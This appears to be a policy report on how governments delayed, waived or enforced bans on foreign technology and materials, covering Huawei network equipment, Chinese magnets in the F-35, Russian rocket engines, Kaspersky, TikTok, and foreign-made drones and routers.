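Before 2025, the main obstacle was money. A carrier with 39.5% of its costs covered could start the work but could not be sure of paying for the rest. The number of completed projects quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, after full funding arrived. The approaching deadline also pushed carriers to finish, so the funding probably does not explain the whole increase.

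Once funding was available, shortages became the larger problem. In the spring of 2026, about 35% of the carriers still filing progress updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share in the previous report. Carriers stop filing updates when they finish, which may explain part of the increase. About 15% cited a lack of workers, 15% the weather and 11% permits or access to sites.

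Few of these delays had to do with finding a substitute for Huawei. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers. Because of demand from data centers, Viaero could not get enough power units and NfinityLink faced a wait of up to a year for core network equipment. New Wave, in Illinois, could not hire tower crews because other federal broadband programs were paying for the same crews. An extension can solve the problem for the FCC's carriers, which had alternatives to Huawei and were waiting for delivery, but not for USAID's contractors in Egypt, which had no compliant phone company to switch to.

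Keeping customers connected was a separate difficulty. Gogo, which provides internet service to business aircraft, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country over at once, after flight tests and aviation approval. Its supplier was many months late with the software. If the FCC had held Gogo to the May 8 deadline, the company would have had to break the rules or cut off its customers.

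### Britain

In January 2020 Britain gave phone companies three years to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, the central systems that route all traffic, and to limit its share of the radio equipment at the edge to less than 35%. Six months later it ordered them to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove Huawei from their 5G networks entirely by the end of 2027.

Britain cited American export controls as the reason for the change. The Commerce Department had moved in May 2020 to stop Huawei from using chips made with American technology, and Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for the equipment Huawei would build without those chips. The export controls thus led Britain to remove Huawei equipment, although they did not require it to do so.

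Concern about service largely determined the length of the deadline. Just before the decision, Philip Jansen, then chief executive of the phone company BT, said BT would ideally want seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G network and could probably do it in five, but that going too fast risked outages. Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the restrictions would delay 5G by a total of two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Phone companies had to pay, rather than the government.

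In October 2022 the British government turned the policy into binding legal notices. It kept the 2027 deadline but moved the date for removing Huawei from the core of phone networks from January to December 2023, after phone companies pointed to the pandemic and supply problems. BT missed the later date too, for a small part of its traffic. British phone companies had no subsidy, but they are much larger than the American rural carriers and had more than seven years to spread the cost of replacing equipment that would have needed replacing eventually.

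### Germany and the European Union

Germany depended more heavily on Huawei. The Danish consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment. A 2021 law gave the interior ministry power to ban components from untrustworthy suppliers, and in September 2023 the ministry proposed using it against Huawei and ZTE. The proposal would have required phone companies to remove both firms' equipment from their core networks by the beginning of 2026 and cut the two firms' share elsewhere to 25% by October 2026.

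The phone companies objected, and so did the digital ministry, which worried about cost and the effect on service. In July 2024 the government settled for an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The companies have until the end of 2026 to remove the Chinese firms' critical components from the 5G core, and until the end of 2029 to replace the software that manages the radio and transmission networks. The first deadline should be easy to meet, because the companies had already turned mostly to other suppliers for the core. The agreement left out the hard part of the original proposal, the limit on radio equipment, so Huawei's antennas can stay.

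Germany therefore delayed the deadline and also reduced what the companies had to remove, largely for political reasons. Money and service were concerns, but Britain had the same concerns and still ordered full removal from 5G. Germany's carmakers and other exporters rely on the Chinese market, so Berlin had reason to fear retaliation. There is also a technical argument for the compromise, because whoever controls the management software has much more power over a network than the maker of an antenna. That argument is weaker if the antenna's software still needs updates from Huawei. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would replace Huawei components where possible and keep the company out of future 6G networks.

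For the rest of the European Union the rules have been voluntary, and the European Commission could only urge countries to follow them. In January 2020 the Commission and the member states agreed on a "toolbox" of 5G security measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 countries had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would give mobile phone companies 36 months to remove key components made by suppliers on an official high-risk list. Deadlines for fixed-line and satellite networks would follow. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, including those that had chosen not to act under the EU's 5G security toolbox. The 36 months would begin only when the list was published, so a government that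 wanted to protect Huawei could try to delay the list or keep the company off it instead of asking for an extension.

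## How often does the Pentagon waive its own bans on foreign parts?

The Pentagon had rules against foreign materials in its equipment decades before Congress banned Huawei, and it has waived them for some of its most important weapons. The best-documented waivers are of the rule on specialty metals, the high-performance alloys in jet engines, ship hulls and radar magnets. Public records point to eight national security waivers of that rule since 2009, and the three for the F-35 fighter covered 241 aircraft. The Pentagon can also waive the rule when contractors cannot find compliant materials in time, but it publishes no total for those waivers.

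### The rules and their waiver tests

The oldest rule is the Berry Amendment of 1941, which requires the Pentagon to buy American-made food, clothing, textiles and hand tools. (The Buy American Act, which also binds civilian agencies, has its own waivers.) Congress added specialty metals in the early 1970s and gave them a separate law in 2006. It wanted to keep a domestic metals industry that could meet defense needs, according to GAO's *Specialty Metals* (2014). The metals rule therefore applies to friendly countries as well as China, unless the country has an agreement with the Pentagon.

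Later bans target adversaries. A law dating from the fiscal 2019 NDAA bars the Pentagon from buying certain magnets and metals from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Section 805 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA bans purchases from companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). The fiscal 2026 NDAA added advanced batteries, 3D printers, and computers from Chinese-owned manufacturers, as King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) describes.

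| Rule | What the Pentagon may not buy | What justifies a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Berry Amendment | Foreign food, clothing, textiles and hand tools | American goods of satisfactory quality are not available in sufficient quantity, when needed, at US market prices |
| Specialty metals | Weapons containing titanium, certain steels or magnet alloys melted outside the US and partner countries | Compliant metal is not available when needed at a fair price; or, for items already made, national security requires accepting them |
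| Magnets and critical materials | Two types of rare-earth magnet, tungsten, tantalum and molybdenum from the four adversaries | The same two grounds, with tighter conditions from January 1, 2027 |
| Section 805 | Anything from a listed company; from June 30, 2027, also goods and services that incorporate its products | A compelling justification for more time, and a phase-out plan |
| Advanced batteries | Batteries, cells and key components tied to a "foreign entity of concern" | The Pentagon cannot otherwise meet a mission need; the waiver is time-limited |

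The national security waiver for specialty metals is unusual because an official can grant it only after someone has discovered the banned metal, to accept goods that a contractor has already bought or built. The official must put the finding in writing, state how many items it covers and for how long, and tell Congress beforehand or, in urgent cases, within seven days. The Pentagon must also determine whether the contractor knowingly broke the rule, and the contractor must produce a plan for complying in future.

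Many uses need no waiver because the law exempts them. Most off-the-shelf commercial goods are exempt. So are parts in which noncompliant metal makes up less than 2% of the specialty metal by weight, though this exemption does not cover high-performance magnets. In 2014 manufacturers in 23 partner countries, including Germany and Britain, could use specialty metal from anywhere, even China, in parts for American weapons, while American companies making the same parts could not. The later ban on magnets from the four adversaries has no such exemption for allied manufacturers.

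### Chinese magnets in the F-35, 2012 to 2014

An exemption once let arms makers buy electronic components containing high-performance magnets made of foreign metal. Congress ended it in the fiscal 2008 NDAA, which also created the national security waiver, and the Pentagon changed its contract rules in July 2009. Three companies kept buying these magnets, and nobody noticed for three years. Their purchase orders still cited the old terms, or in one case the government's own contract did.

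In August 2012 Northrop Grumman found Japanese magnets in the radar it builds for the F-35. It told Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, which told the Pentagon. Reuters (2014), citing Pentagon documents, reported that a review of the whole aircraft then found that the same radar contained $2 magnets from a company in Chengdu. The review also found that Honeywell had used Chinese magnets in devices that help position the doors and landing gear.

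Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief arms buyer, signed a waiver for the radar in November 2012 and one for Honeywell's devices in April 2013. Together they covered 115 test, training and production aircraft. Kendall argued that without the waivers, the Pentagon would face production delays and millions of dollars in refitting costs, and the Marine Corps might not be able to use the jets in combat from mid-2015. In one case, replacing the Chinese magnets with American ones would have cost $10.8 million and taken about 25,000 hours of work.

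The waivers set out how the companies would buy compliant metal and which future units would contain it. The Pentagon planned to replace some parts on existing aircraft during routine maintenance and leave others in place. A senior defense official told Reuters (2014) that it made no sense to break open a radar worth millions to replace "twenty dollars' worth of magnets."

Honeywell's Chinese subsidiary had also built thermal sensors for the F-35. The Pentagon decided that these needed no waiver because the subsidiary belonged to an American company, although a senior official had to sign a waiver for a $2 magnet from Chengdu. Honeywell later moved the work to Michigan, and the Justice Department opened an investigation into its import and export procedures.

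Northrop's discovery led contractors to check similar radars. In the spring of 2013, Kendall waived the rule for magnets in the F-16 and the B-1 bomber, but required the contractors to pay for the corrective work. By October 2014 the Pentagon had not suspended any of the companies from government work, although investigations into four of the six cases were still open.

### The 2022 delivery halt

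The 2012 review missed a magnet in Honeywell's turbomachine, which supplies the F-35's starting and emergency power. In August 2022 the Pentagon's contract management agency told the F-35 office that the magnet contained a samarium-cobalt alloy from China. Contractors had reported it voluntarily, according to a spokesman quoted in Politico's *Pentagon suspends F-35 deliveries after discovering materials from China*. The alloy came from a supplier three tiers below Lockheed. The part had been in the aircraft since 2003, according to *F-35s all contain banned China-made alloy, Pentagon says*, so hundreds of jets were already flying with it.

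The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s on September 7. Two days later William LaPlante, who by then held Kendall's old job, told reporters that a waiver was likely if the part posed no security or safety problem. LaPlante signed one a month later, and deliveries resumed on October 8. The waiver covered 126 aircraft that Lockheed was building or waiting to hand over, the last of them due by October 31, 2023. Eighteen finished jets had accumulated during the halt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets*.

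LaPlante's formal reason was that national security required accepting the aircraft. In a letter to Congress, quoted by Breaking Defense (2022), he added that F-35s had flown more than 500,000 hours without a failure traced to these magnets. The Pentagon had also found that the part could not transmit data. Honeywell had already found another source for the alloy and expected to install parts made with it from November. Jets delivered earlier kept the Chinese magnets.

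The halt probably had little effect on the replacement, which had already started. But the contractors changed suppliers within about three months of the report, and the waiver ended with a specified batch of aircraft. Judging by the F-35 case, the specialty-metals rule is weak at keeping banned metal out but better at getting contractors to replace it once someone finds it.

### How reliable the counts are

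GAO counted six national security waivers between 2009 and 2014. Two were for the F-35, and the F-16 and the B-1 had one each. Another covered titanium in a missile developed with Japan under an agreement that did not mention the rule. The sixth, for a Marine Corps ground radar, proved unnecessary because program delays gave the contractor time to deliver compliant parts.

The Department of Defense's web page *Restrictions on Specialty Metals* also lists six waivers, but not the same six as GAO. It leaves out the ground radar and includes the C-130J transport plane and the AIM-9X missile, which GAO does not list, although GAO had met C-130 officials to discuss a possible waiver request. It also omits the 2022 waiver for the F-35. Combining the two lists, dropping the unused radar waiver and adding the 2022 one gives eight. There may be others, since the Pentagon evidently did not keep the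 page up to date.

Even an accurate total would cover only the breaches that someone found. GAO concluded that the Pentagon learns of them mainly when contractors report themselves. The Pentagon estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). A breach can go unnoticed for a long time even on a closely watched program, as happened with the F-35's turbomachine. A rise in waivers could mean that contractors are breaking the rule more often or that they are checking more carefully. The cluster in 2012 and 2013 arose because one company found a problem and others then checked for the same thing.

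Waivers for unavailable materials are even harder to count. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can approve them for specialty metals one contract at a time. The Pentagon's page on the procedure gives no figures. The Berry Amendment allows similar decisions for food and clothing.

Congress has also had trouble keeping track of waivers. The Pentagon never notified Congress of the missile waiver, and gave notice of the B-1 waiver only on the day an official signed it. Officials blamed this on not having a central office for waivers, and then set one up. At GAO's urging, the Pentagon also agreed to publish its list of waivers, which led to the web page.

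### The Russian rocket engine

Congress itself loosened the ban on Russian rocket engines, and the Pentagon finished phasing them out once it had a substitute. The Russian company Energomash makes the RD-180 engine, which powers the first stage of the Atlas V rocket. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, used the Atlas V to launch many of America's military and spy satellites. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, members of Congress objected to buying the engine, and a Russian deputy prime minister threatened to stop selling it for military launches.

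Section 1608 of the fiscal 2015 NDAA, enacted in December 2014, barred the Pentagon from awarding new launch contracts that relied on Russian engines. It exempted launches under a large 2013 Air Force contract with ULA, and engines that ULA had paid for or firmly ordered before February 2014. The defense secretary could also waive the ban by certifying to Congress, 30 days in advance, that national security required the waiver and that no launch without Russian engines was available at a fair price.

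ULA complained that this left it too few engines to compete for new work. In November 2015 it declined to bid on a GPS satellite launch, partly for that reason. Pentagon leaders wanted two independent launch companies in case an accident grounded one company's rockets. ULA also had the Delta IV, which used American engines but cost much more than the Atlas V. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, replied that the Delta IV and SpaceX's Falcon 9 could fill the gap, and that buying RD-180s sent money to allies of President Vladimir Putin.

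The fiscal 2016 NDAA raised the allowance for competitive launches to nine engines. Weeks later, a spending law let companies compete for that year's launches regardless of where their engines were made. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, where ULA builds its rockets, backed the change. In December 2016, Congress compromised by allowing up to 18 more engines for contracts awarded by the end of 2022.

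ULA meanwhile developed a new rocket, the Vulcan, with engines from the American company Blue Origin, and the Air Force paid part of the cost. By 2021 ULA had received its last RD-180s and stopped selling Atlas V launches. When Russia cut off engine sales and support in March 2022, after invading Ukraine, ULA already had the engines it needed.

The Vulcan first flew in January 2024, years behind schedule, and the delay led the Space Force to move one mission back to the Atlas V. That mission, in July 2024, was the last US military launch on a Russian engine, nearly ten years after Congress passed the ban. The Space Force certified the Vulcan in March 2025. ULA still had Atlas V rockets to fly for commercial customers, whom the ban did not cover.

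The December 2014 law was stricter than the Pentagon could manage at the time. But the revised law publicly capped the number of engines and set a deadline, so ULA knew how long it had and anyone could check the limit. The ban may not deserve all the credit, since SpaceX's lower prices were also pushing ULA to replace its old rockets, and Russia's threats made the engine a risky choice regardless of what Congress did.

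### Magnets and critical materials from 2027

Contractors may find Chinese magnets harder to replace than Russian engines. Until now, the ban on magnets and metals from the four adversaries has mostly covered material melted or produced in those countries. From January 1, 2027, it also covers material mined, refined or separated there. An American-made magnet containing Chinese rare earths could therefore stop complying on that date.

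Abigail Hunter, who runs a minerals program at SAFE, a group that campaigns for domestic supply chains, argues that officials' discretion has "overwhelmed the rule itself." *The devil was in the waivers* (Hunter, 2026) blames the shortage of suppliers as much as the contractors. China was the only viable source for many of the materials, and testing a new source for a weapon can take years, so waivers became the easiest course. Hunter gives no count of waivers. Honeywell's quick change of alloy in 2022 suggests that contractors can sometimes switch faster, though Honeywell did not have to find a source with no Chinese ore.

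*Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials*, an order President Trump signed on July 20, 2026, tightens the waivers. From January, a contractor that wants a waiver must name the source of the banned material, document "exhaustive efforts" to avoid it or show that nothing else was available, and give a dated plan for removing it. A contractor can no longer claim that no domestic source is available because it has not tested and approved one, unless it is actively working on one and paying for the work. If a contractor lies in its plan or willfully fails to carry it out, the Pentagon must take whatever action it thinks appropriate and can refer the case to prosecutors.

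The order still allows a way around the plan, since the defense secretary or the head of a military department can instead ask the president's national security adviser about a national security waiver. Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026) note in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* that the order does not describe the adviser's role in the decision. They also note that Congress has added molybdenum to the banned materials, but as of July the Pentagon's contract rules did not include it.

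Defense companies have lobbied to delay the January deadline, according to the Financial Times' *Defence groups clamour to delay US ban on Chinese rare earth magnets*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had told major contractors it would still grant waivers in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines for the conflict in Iran using only domestic and allied materials, according to the version of the story in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, fell as much as 9% on the news. Investors evidently expected the waivers to reduce demand for American supplies, which the ban was supposed to increase.

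These waivers can comply with the president's order, which allows them for any contractor with an acceptable plan. Much depends on how strictly the Pentagon reviews the plans, which outsiders will find hard to judge. The order requires the Pentagon to report every six months on continued waivers and the number of plans it has accepted, but the reports go to the national security adviser, may include a classified annex, and end in January 2028.

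### Section 805 in 2026

Since June 30, 2026, Section 805 has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on the 1260H list or companies they control. From June 30, 2027, it will also bar the Pentagon from buying goods or services that incorporate those companies' products, whoever sells them. The second ban will affect far more contractors, because many do not know what their own suppliers buy. Hunter cites research finding that only 6% of the Pentagon's main contractors have mapped their supply chains.

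The list is also growing. In 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, 48 of them subsidiaries, and removed ten (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*). The new entries include companies in AI, consumer electronics and semiconductors. One of them, Alibaba, has sued the Pentagon over its listing. Each addition can leave a contractor in breach because of a supplier it chose before the supplier was listed.

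The Pentagon, now officially called the Department of War, has published its waiver procedure on a web page titled *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*. Applicants fill in a form and send a cover letter, a justification and a phase-out plan. The justification must explain how critical the item is to the mission, how losing it would affect the program, and why the market offers no mature alternative. The plan must include the specific actions the company will take, milestones, a timeline and the resources the company has set aside.

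These requirements resemble those for agency-head waivers under Section 889, which gave companies more time to comply and then expired. They are much stricter than the broad national security test the intelligence director used to excuse most of the Pentagon's transactions in 2020. But the page sets no maximum length for a waiver, so each waiver's length will depend on the timeline officials accept.

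The page doesn't list any companies that have received waivers, and the Pentagon has not published a count. There may be few waivers so far, since the first step affects only companies that sell directly to the Pentagon. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, has been urging contractors to apply early, saying in Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) that applying in 2027 would be "a painful process for everyone." Contractors also had warning of the magnet deadline, which Congress set years in advance, but many still asked for more time in the last months before it.

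## Why did some bans on software, apps and drones hold while others were suspended?

How hard a product is to replace does not fully explain which bans hold. An office can replace its antivirus program in an afternoon, while the Pentagon can take years to approve a new magnet, so bans on software should need almost no waivers. As expected, the ban on Kaspersky took effect on schedule each time the government widened it. But the government declined to enforce the TikTok ban for a year, even though anyone can delete the app in seconds. The FCC's ban on foreign-made drones took effect at once, and officials then began excusing manufacturers one by one.

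### Kaspersky

GSA took Kaspersky off its list of approved vendors on July 11, 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). Two months later the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products. Elaine Duke, then the acting secretary, cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, C4ISRNET (2017) reported.

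The order (*BOD 17-01*, on the website of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency) gave agencies 30 days to find the software and 60 days to write a removal plan. On day 90 they had to start carrying out the plan, then report every 30 days until they finished. News reports described 90 days as the deadline for removing the software, but the order gave agencies longer. Agencies had to pay for the work from their own budgets.

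Homeland Security's order against Kaspersky had no waiver procedure, but the department kept the power to change course if it received new information. It invited Kaspersky to respond in writing, and Duke upheld the order in December after reading the response. The order exempted national security systems and some Pentagon and intelligence systems, which the department has no power to regulate. It also exempted Kaspersky's training and threat reports, and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

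Congress closed most of those gaps in the fiscal 2018 NDAA. From October 1, 2018, no part of the federal government could use any product or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part", a phrase that covers code inside another company's product. The provision has no waiver clause and no exemption for research or intelligence work, so only Congress could loosen it. Kaspersky sued over both the order and the law, and lost in the trial court and on appeal in 2018.

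Agencies had little Kaspersky software to remove. By November 2017 nearly all of them had reported back to Homeland Security, and only about 15% had found any. The department did not publish the date the last agency finished, so the speed of removal is uncertain. The ban also seems to have had gaps, since GSA's inspectors later found the antivirus software in GSA's online store. But no agency is known to have asked for more time.

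The Commerce Department's June 2024 ban covered far more people. Kaspersky had to stop signing up American customers on July 20 and stop sending them updates on September 29. CISA's page wrongly states that this ban has no exceptions and that it was made under the Entity List. Commerce used separate powers over technology supply chains, and it let Kaspersky keep selling training, threat reports and advice.

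Kaspersky began closing its American business in July. In September it moved its American antivirus customers, about a million people, to UltraAV, made by the American company Pango. On many Windows computers UltraAV installed itself, which alarmed people who had missed the emails about it. Commerce did not extend either deadline.

Kaspersky's customers had plenty of alternatives. The company ranked fourth in the world among antivirus companies by revenue, according to MacTech (2017), and Windows includes a free antivirus program. These alternatives explain why removal was cheap and why nobody needed to lobby for a delay. They do not fully explain why the government kept the ban, because TikTok's users also had other apps.

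### TikTok on government devices

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. In late February 2023, the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove the app. In June, a contracting rule extended the ban to phones that contractors' employees use for government work, including their own.

The law banning TikTok on federal government devices allows exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies that use an exception must document how they are reducing the risk. No public count of these exceptions exists, but nobody has postponed or suspended the ban. It restricts federal employees little, since they can still use TikTok on a personal phone that they do not use for contract work. The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025, while the device ban was still law.

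### The TikTok divestiture law

The law that President Biden signed in April 2024 applied to everyone else. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app. After that, an app store or hosting company that kept it running could owe up to $5,000 for each user. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok shut itself down late on January 18, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The app came back about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised an order to delay the ban.

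President Trump signed that order on his first day in office and four more in the following eight months. The last one lists the dates of the others.

| Signed | Enforcement paused until | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | 75 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 | 75 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | 90 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | 90 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 | 38 |

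The fifth order ran for 120 days from its signing, but most of that time overlapped with the fourth. Together the orders paused enforcement for 368 days, about four times the single 90-day extension that Congress had allowed.

In September 2025, the president declared that the TikTok sale would satisfy the law once the companies signed. ByteDance did not sign binding agreements for a joint venture until December, according to Fortune (2025). The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause ran out. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit on ownership by a foreign adversary.

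ByteDance kept some ties to TikTok's American business after the sale. It handed over only parts of that business, and TikTok's chief executive, who still runs the app worldwide for ByteDance, has a seat on the new company's board, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026). The law forbids ByteDance and the new company to cooperate in running the algorithm that chooses videos. The September order requires the new company to retrain that algorithm under the supervision of American security partners and to store sensitive user data with an American cloud company. It was up to the president to decide whether this was enough separation.

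The deal is the best argument that the ban worked. ByteDance had refused to sell, and it gave up majority ownership while under threat of a ban. An earlier threat had achieved much less. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American operations within 90 days. The government extended that deadline twice and then let it pass without acting. The order stayed in effect until September 2025, when Trump rewrote it to fit the joint venture.

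### How non-enforcement differs from a waiver

A waiver makes the excused conduct legal, but the TikTok orders only told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, so Apple and Google would still be breaking the law if they carried the app. They evidently saw the difference, because they did not restore TikTok to their stores until February 13, more than three weeks after the first order and after the attorney general had written to assure them that they would face no penalty.

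The orders were meant to make that assurance permanent. The fourth order, published in the Federal Register as *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025), bars the Justice Department from ever penalizing companies for what they did during the pauses. It also directs the attorney general to inform each company that "there has been no violation of the statute" and to resist attempts by states or private parties to enforce the law. In its letters, the department went further and gave up its claims against the companies.

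No court has tested these promises. The fourth order includes a standard clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A later president could revoke the orders, and the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. The theoretical maximum penalty is $850 billion, or $5,000 for each of 170 million users. A court is unlikely to impose anything close to that on a company that relied on the attorney general's word, but a waiver would have left no such risk.

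By not enforcing the law, the president also avoided the certifications required for the extension it allows, and he could repeat the order as often as he liked. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so no other official could step in.

Supporters of the pauses can point out that prosecutors always choose which cases to bring, and that shutting down TikTok during talks could have destroyed the value of what ByteDance was selling. That argument is stronger for the last pause, which gave the parties time to complete a plan they had already presented, than for the first, which the president signed when there was no agreed buyer.

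### Drones in government

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the drones that Americans fly, including many that police and fire departments use. The fiscal 2020 NDAA barred the Pentagon from buying or flying drones made in China or containing certain Chinese parts. The law exempted intelligence work and training against enemy drones. It also let the defense secretary waive the ban in individual cases by certifying to Congress that the national interest required it.

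In January 2020 the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones over the same concerns, but it kept flying them in emergencies such as wildfires and searches for missing people.

The American Security Drone Act, part of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, extended the restrictions to the whole federal government. Agencies had to stop buying drones from Chinese companies in December 2023, and had until December 22, 2025 to stop flying them or paying for them with grants. The act itself includes exceptions for many agencies. Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice may use the drones for purposes such as testing, counterterrorism and criminal investigations. The Federal Aviation Administration, crash investigators, the government's weather and ocean agency, and wildfire and rescue operations also have exemptions. Any other agency needs the budget office's approval for a waiver and must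 notify Congress.

No public count of these waivers exists. The exemptions cover much of the government's drone use, so they probably reduce the need for waivers.

### The ban on new foreign drones

On the day of the federal deadline, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List. Models it had already authorized could stay on sale, and owners could keep flying them. The ban is harsher on DJI and its Chinese rival Autel than on other manufacturers. DJI and Autel could not escape it by moving production to the United States or licensing a design to an American company, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

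In January 2026, within weeks of the ban, the FCC exempted drones on a list that the Pentagon had already vetted, along with drones that count as American-made under federal purchasing rules. Both exemptions were due to end on January 1, 2027, but in July the FCC extended them by a year. It had also exempted toy drones in June, according to an August notice (FCC, 2026).

Other manufacturers need a conditional approval from the Pentagon or Homeland Security, and the FCC has no say in the result, according to Steptoe. Four companies received the first approvals in March. By September 9, 18 drone makers had approvals, including companies from Norway, Austria and Switzerland, but not DJI or Autel.

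McNabb (2026) argues in *New FCC Language Reveals Next Phase of Trusted Drone Policy* that approval has turned from a temporary exemption into a long-term compliance program. The July decision to remove the end date fits that view. A company now loses its approval only if it lied in its application or breaks the terms, for example by abandoning its plan to move production. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is following its plan, because the plans are not public.

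The approvals have not helped the companies that most worried Congress, so they do little to undermine the ban's main purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as neutral between countries on its face but "widely understood to target technology produced in China". The larger gap is that the ban does not cover older models, so a shop can still sell a DJI drone that the FCC authorized before the ban.

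In July the FCC proposed to end imports and sales of such models from nine companies, including XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Owners could still fly the drones they already have. The FCC had not settled its permanent rules on older equipment by late October, so the ban's effect still depends largely on how fast the old models become obsolete.

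### Routers and other devices

Substitutes were much scarcer when the FCC banned new foreign-made home routers in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) notes that nearly all consumer routers are made abroad, so without exceptions the rule would have stopped almost every new model.

The Pentagon has approved routers faster than drones. In the seven weeks from July 21, the number of router makers with approvals rose from 14 to 21 (FCC, 2026). They include Netgear, Amazon's eero, SpaceX's Starlink and Arcadyan, a Taiwanese company that makes routers for T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon. TP-Link, a leading brand founded in China, was not on the list. More approvals came in November, including one for EnGenius.

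The router approvals expire, and a company that wants an extension must show progress in moving production to the United States, according to the Mobile Internet Resource Center. Netgear's approval expires on October 1, 2027. Until then, nobody can tell whether officials will refuse an extension to a company that has fallen behind.

The FCC has already expanded its waivers for existing routers. The waiver for software updates was due to end on March 1, 2027, but now runs to 2029. The FCC has also let internet providers make hardware changes to routers it had previously authorized. AT&T received permission first, and members of the cable industry's main trade group got a one-year waiver in June, as Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reported. In October the FCC granted one-year waivers that also covered members of ACA Connect, which represents smaller providers.

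The FCC has kept adding to the ban. In July it listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and advanced robots. By September the Pentagon had approved one robot maker, Sweden's Husqvarna. Since October 13 the FCC has also refused to authorize certain devices containing chips from companies on the list. Within days it had blocked two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup*.

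Penalties remain light. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reported that in July the FCC proposed fines totaling about $200,000 against eight companies that had allegedly ignored its questions about banned devices.

### What separated the bans that held

The table compares the bans on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Ban | Substitutes | People affected | Who bore the cost | Who could postpone it | Result |
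|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, federal | Many | Staff at about 15% of agencies | Agencies | Congress, once it was law | Held |
| Kaspersky, nationwide | Many | About a million customers | Mainly Kaspersky | Commerce | Held, on schedule |
| TikTok, federal devices | Personal phones | Federal employees and some contractors | Almost nobody | Congress; agencies can grant exceptions | Held |
| TikTok, nationwide | Rival apps, without the same audience | 170 million users | ByteDance, creators, advertisers | The president, once by law and repeatedly by non-enforcement | Suspended for 368 days, then a sale |
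| New foreign drones and routers | Some drones, few routers | Buyers of new models | Manufacturers, then buyers | Pentagon and Homeland Security, by product | In force, with 39 makers approved by September 9 |

The two TikTok bans are the most useful pair to compare because they involved the same app and owner and much the same security argument. The device ban held, but the nationwide ban did not, because people had more to lose from it. Federal employees lost an app on their work phones, while creators could have lost their livelihoods. Creators could post short videos on Instagram or YouTube, but they could not take their followers with them. TikTok had also become politically valuable. President Trump, who tried to ban it in 2020, credited it after the 2024 election with helping him win over young voters.

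Whether a ban holds depends less on how many people use a product than on whether they lose something they already have. Almost every American home has a router, yet the router ban provoked no public outcry like the one over the TikTok ban. People could keep using their routers and buy older models, so most had no reason to notice the ban. This also spared the government the cost of replacing equipment, which had delayed the removal of Huawei gear from rural networks. But progress is slower because banned products stay in use until they wear out.

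The nationwide ban on Kaspersky did take away software people were using. But it affected a million customers, far fewer than TikTok has, and most of them received a replacement automatically.

The Kaspersky law has no waiver clause and held, but strict drafting seems to have mattered less than this suggests. The TikTok law allowed only one 90-day extension, under strict conditions, and the president bypassed those limits on his first day in office. Congress may find it easiest to leave out waivers when few people would ask for one. If so, the missing clause in the Kaspersky law is partly a sign that the ban was easy to keep, rather than the reason it held.

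Five bans are too few to rank these causes with confidence, especially since nearly all of the causes favored the Kaspersky bans. The drone and router rules suggest that a ban can survive a shortage of substitutes if it includes a way to approve acceptable suppliers. Those approvals are at least published by name, and the router approvals have end dates. The TikTok law had no comparable way to keep the app running during negotiations, beyond one short extension.

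## Why are waivers granted and renewed, and when do they help a ban?

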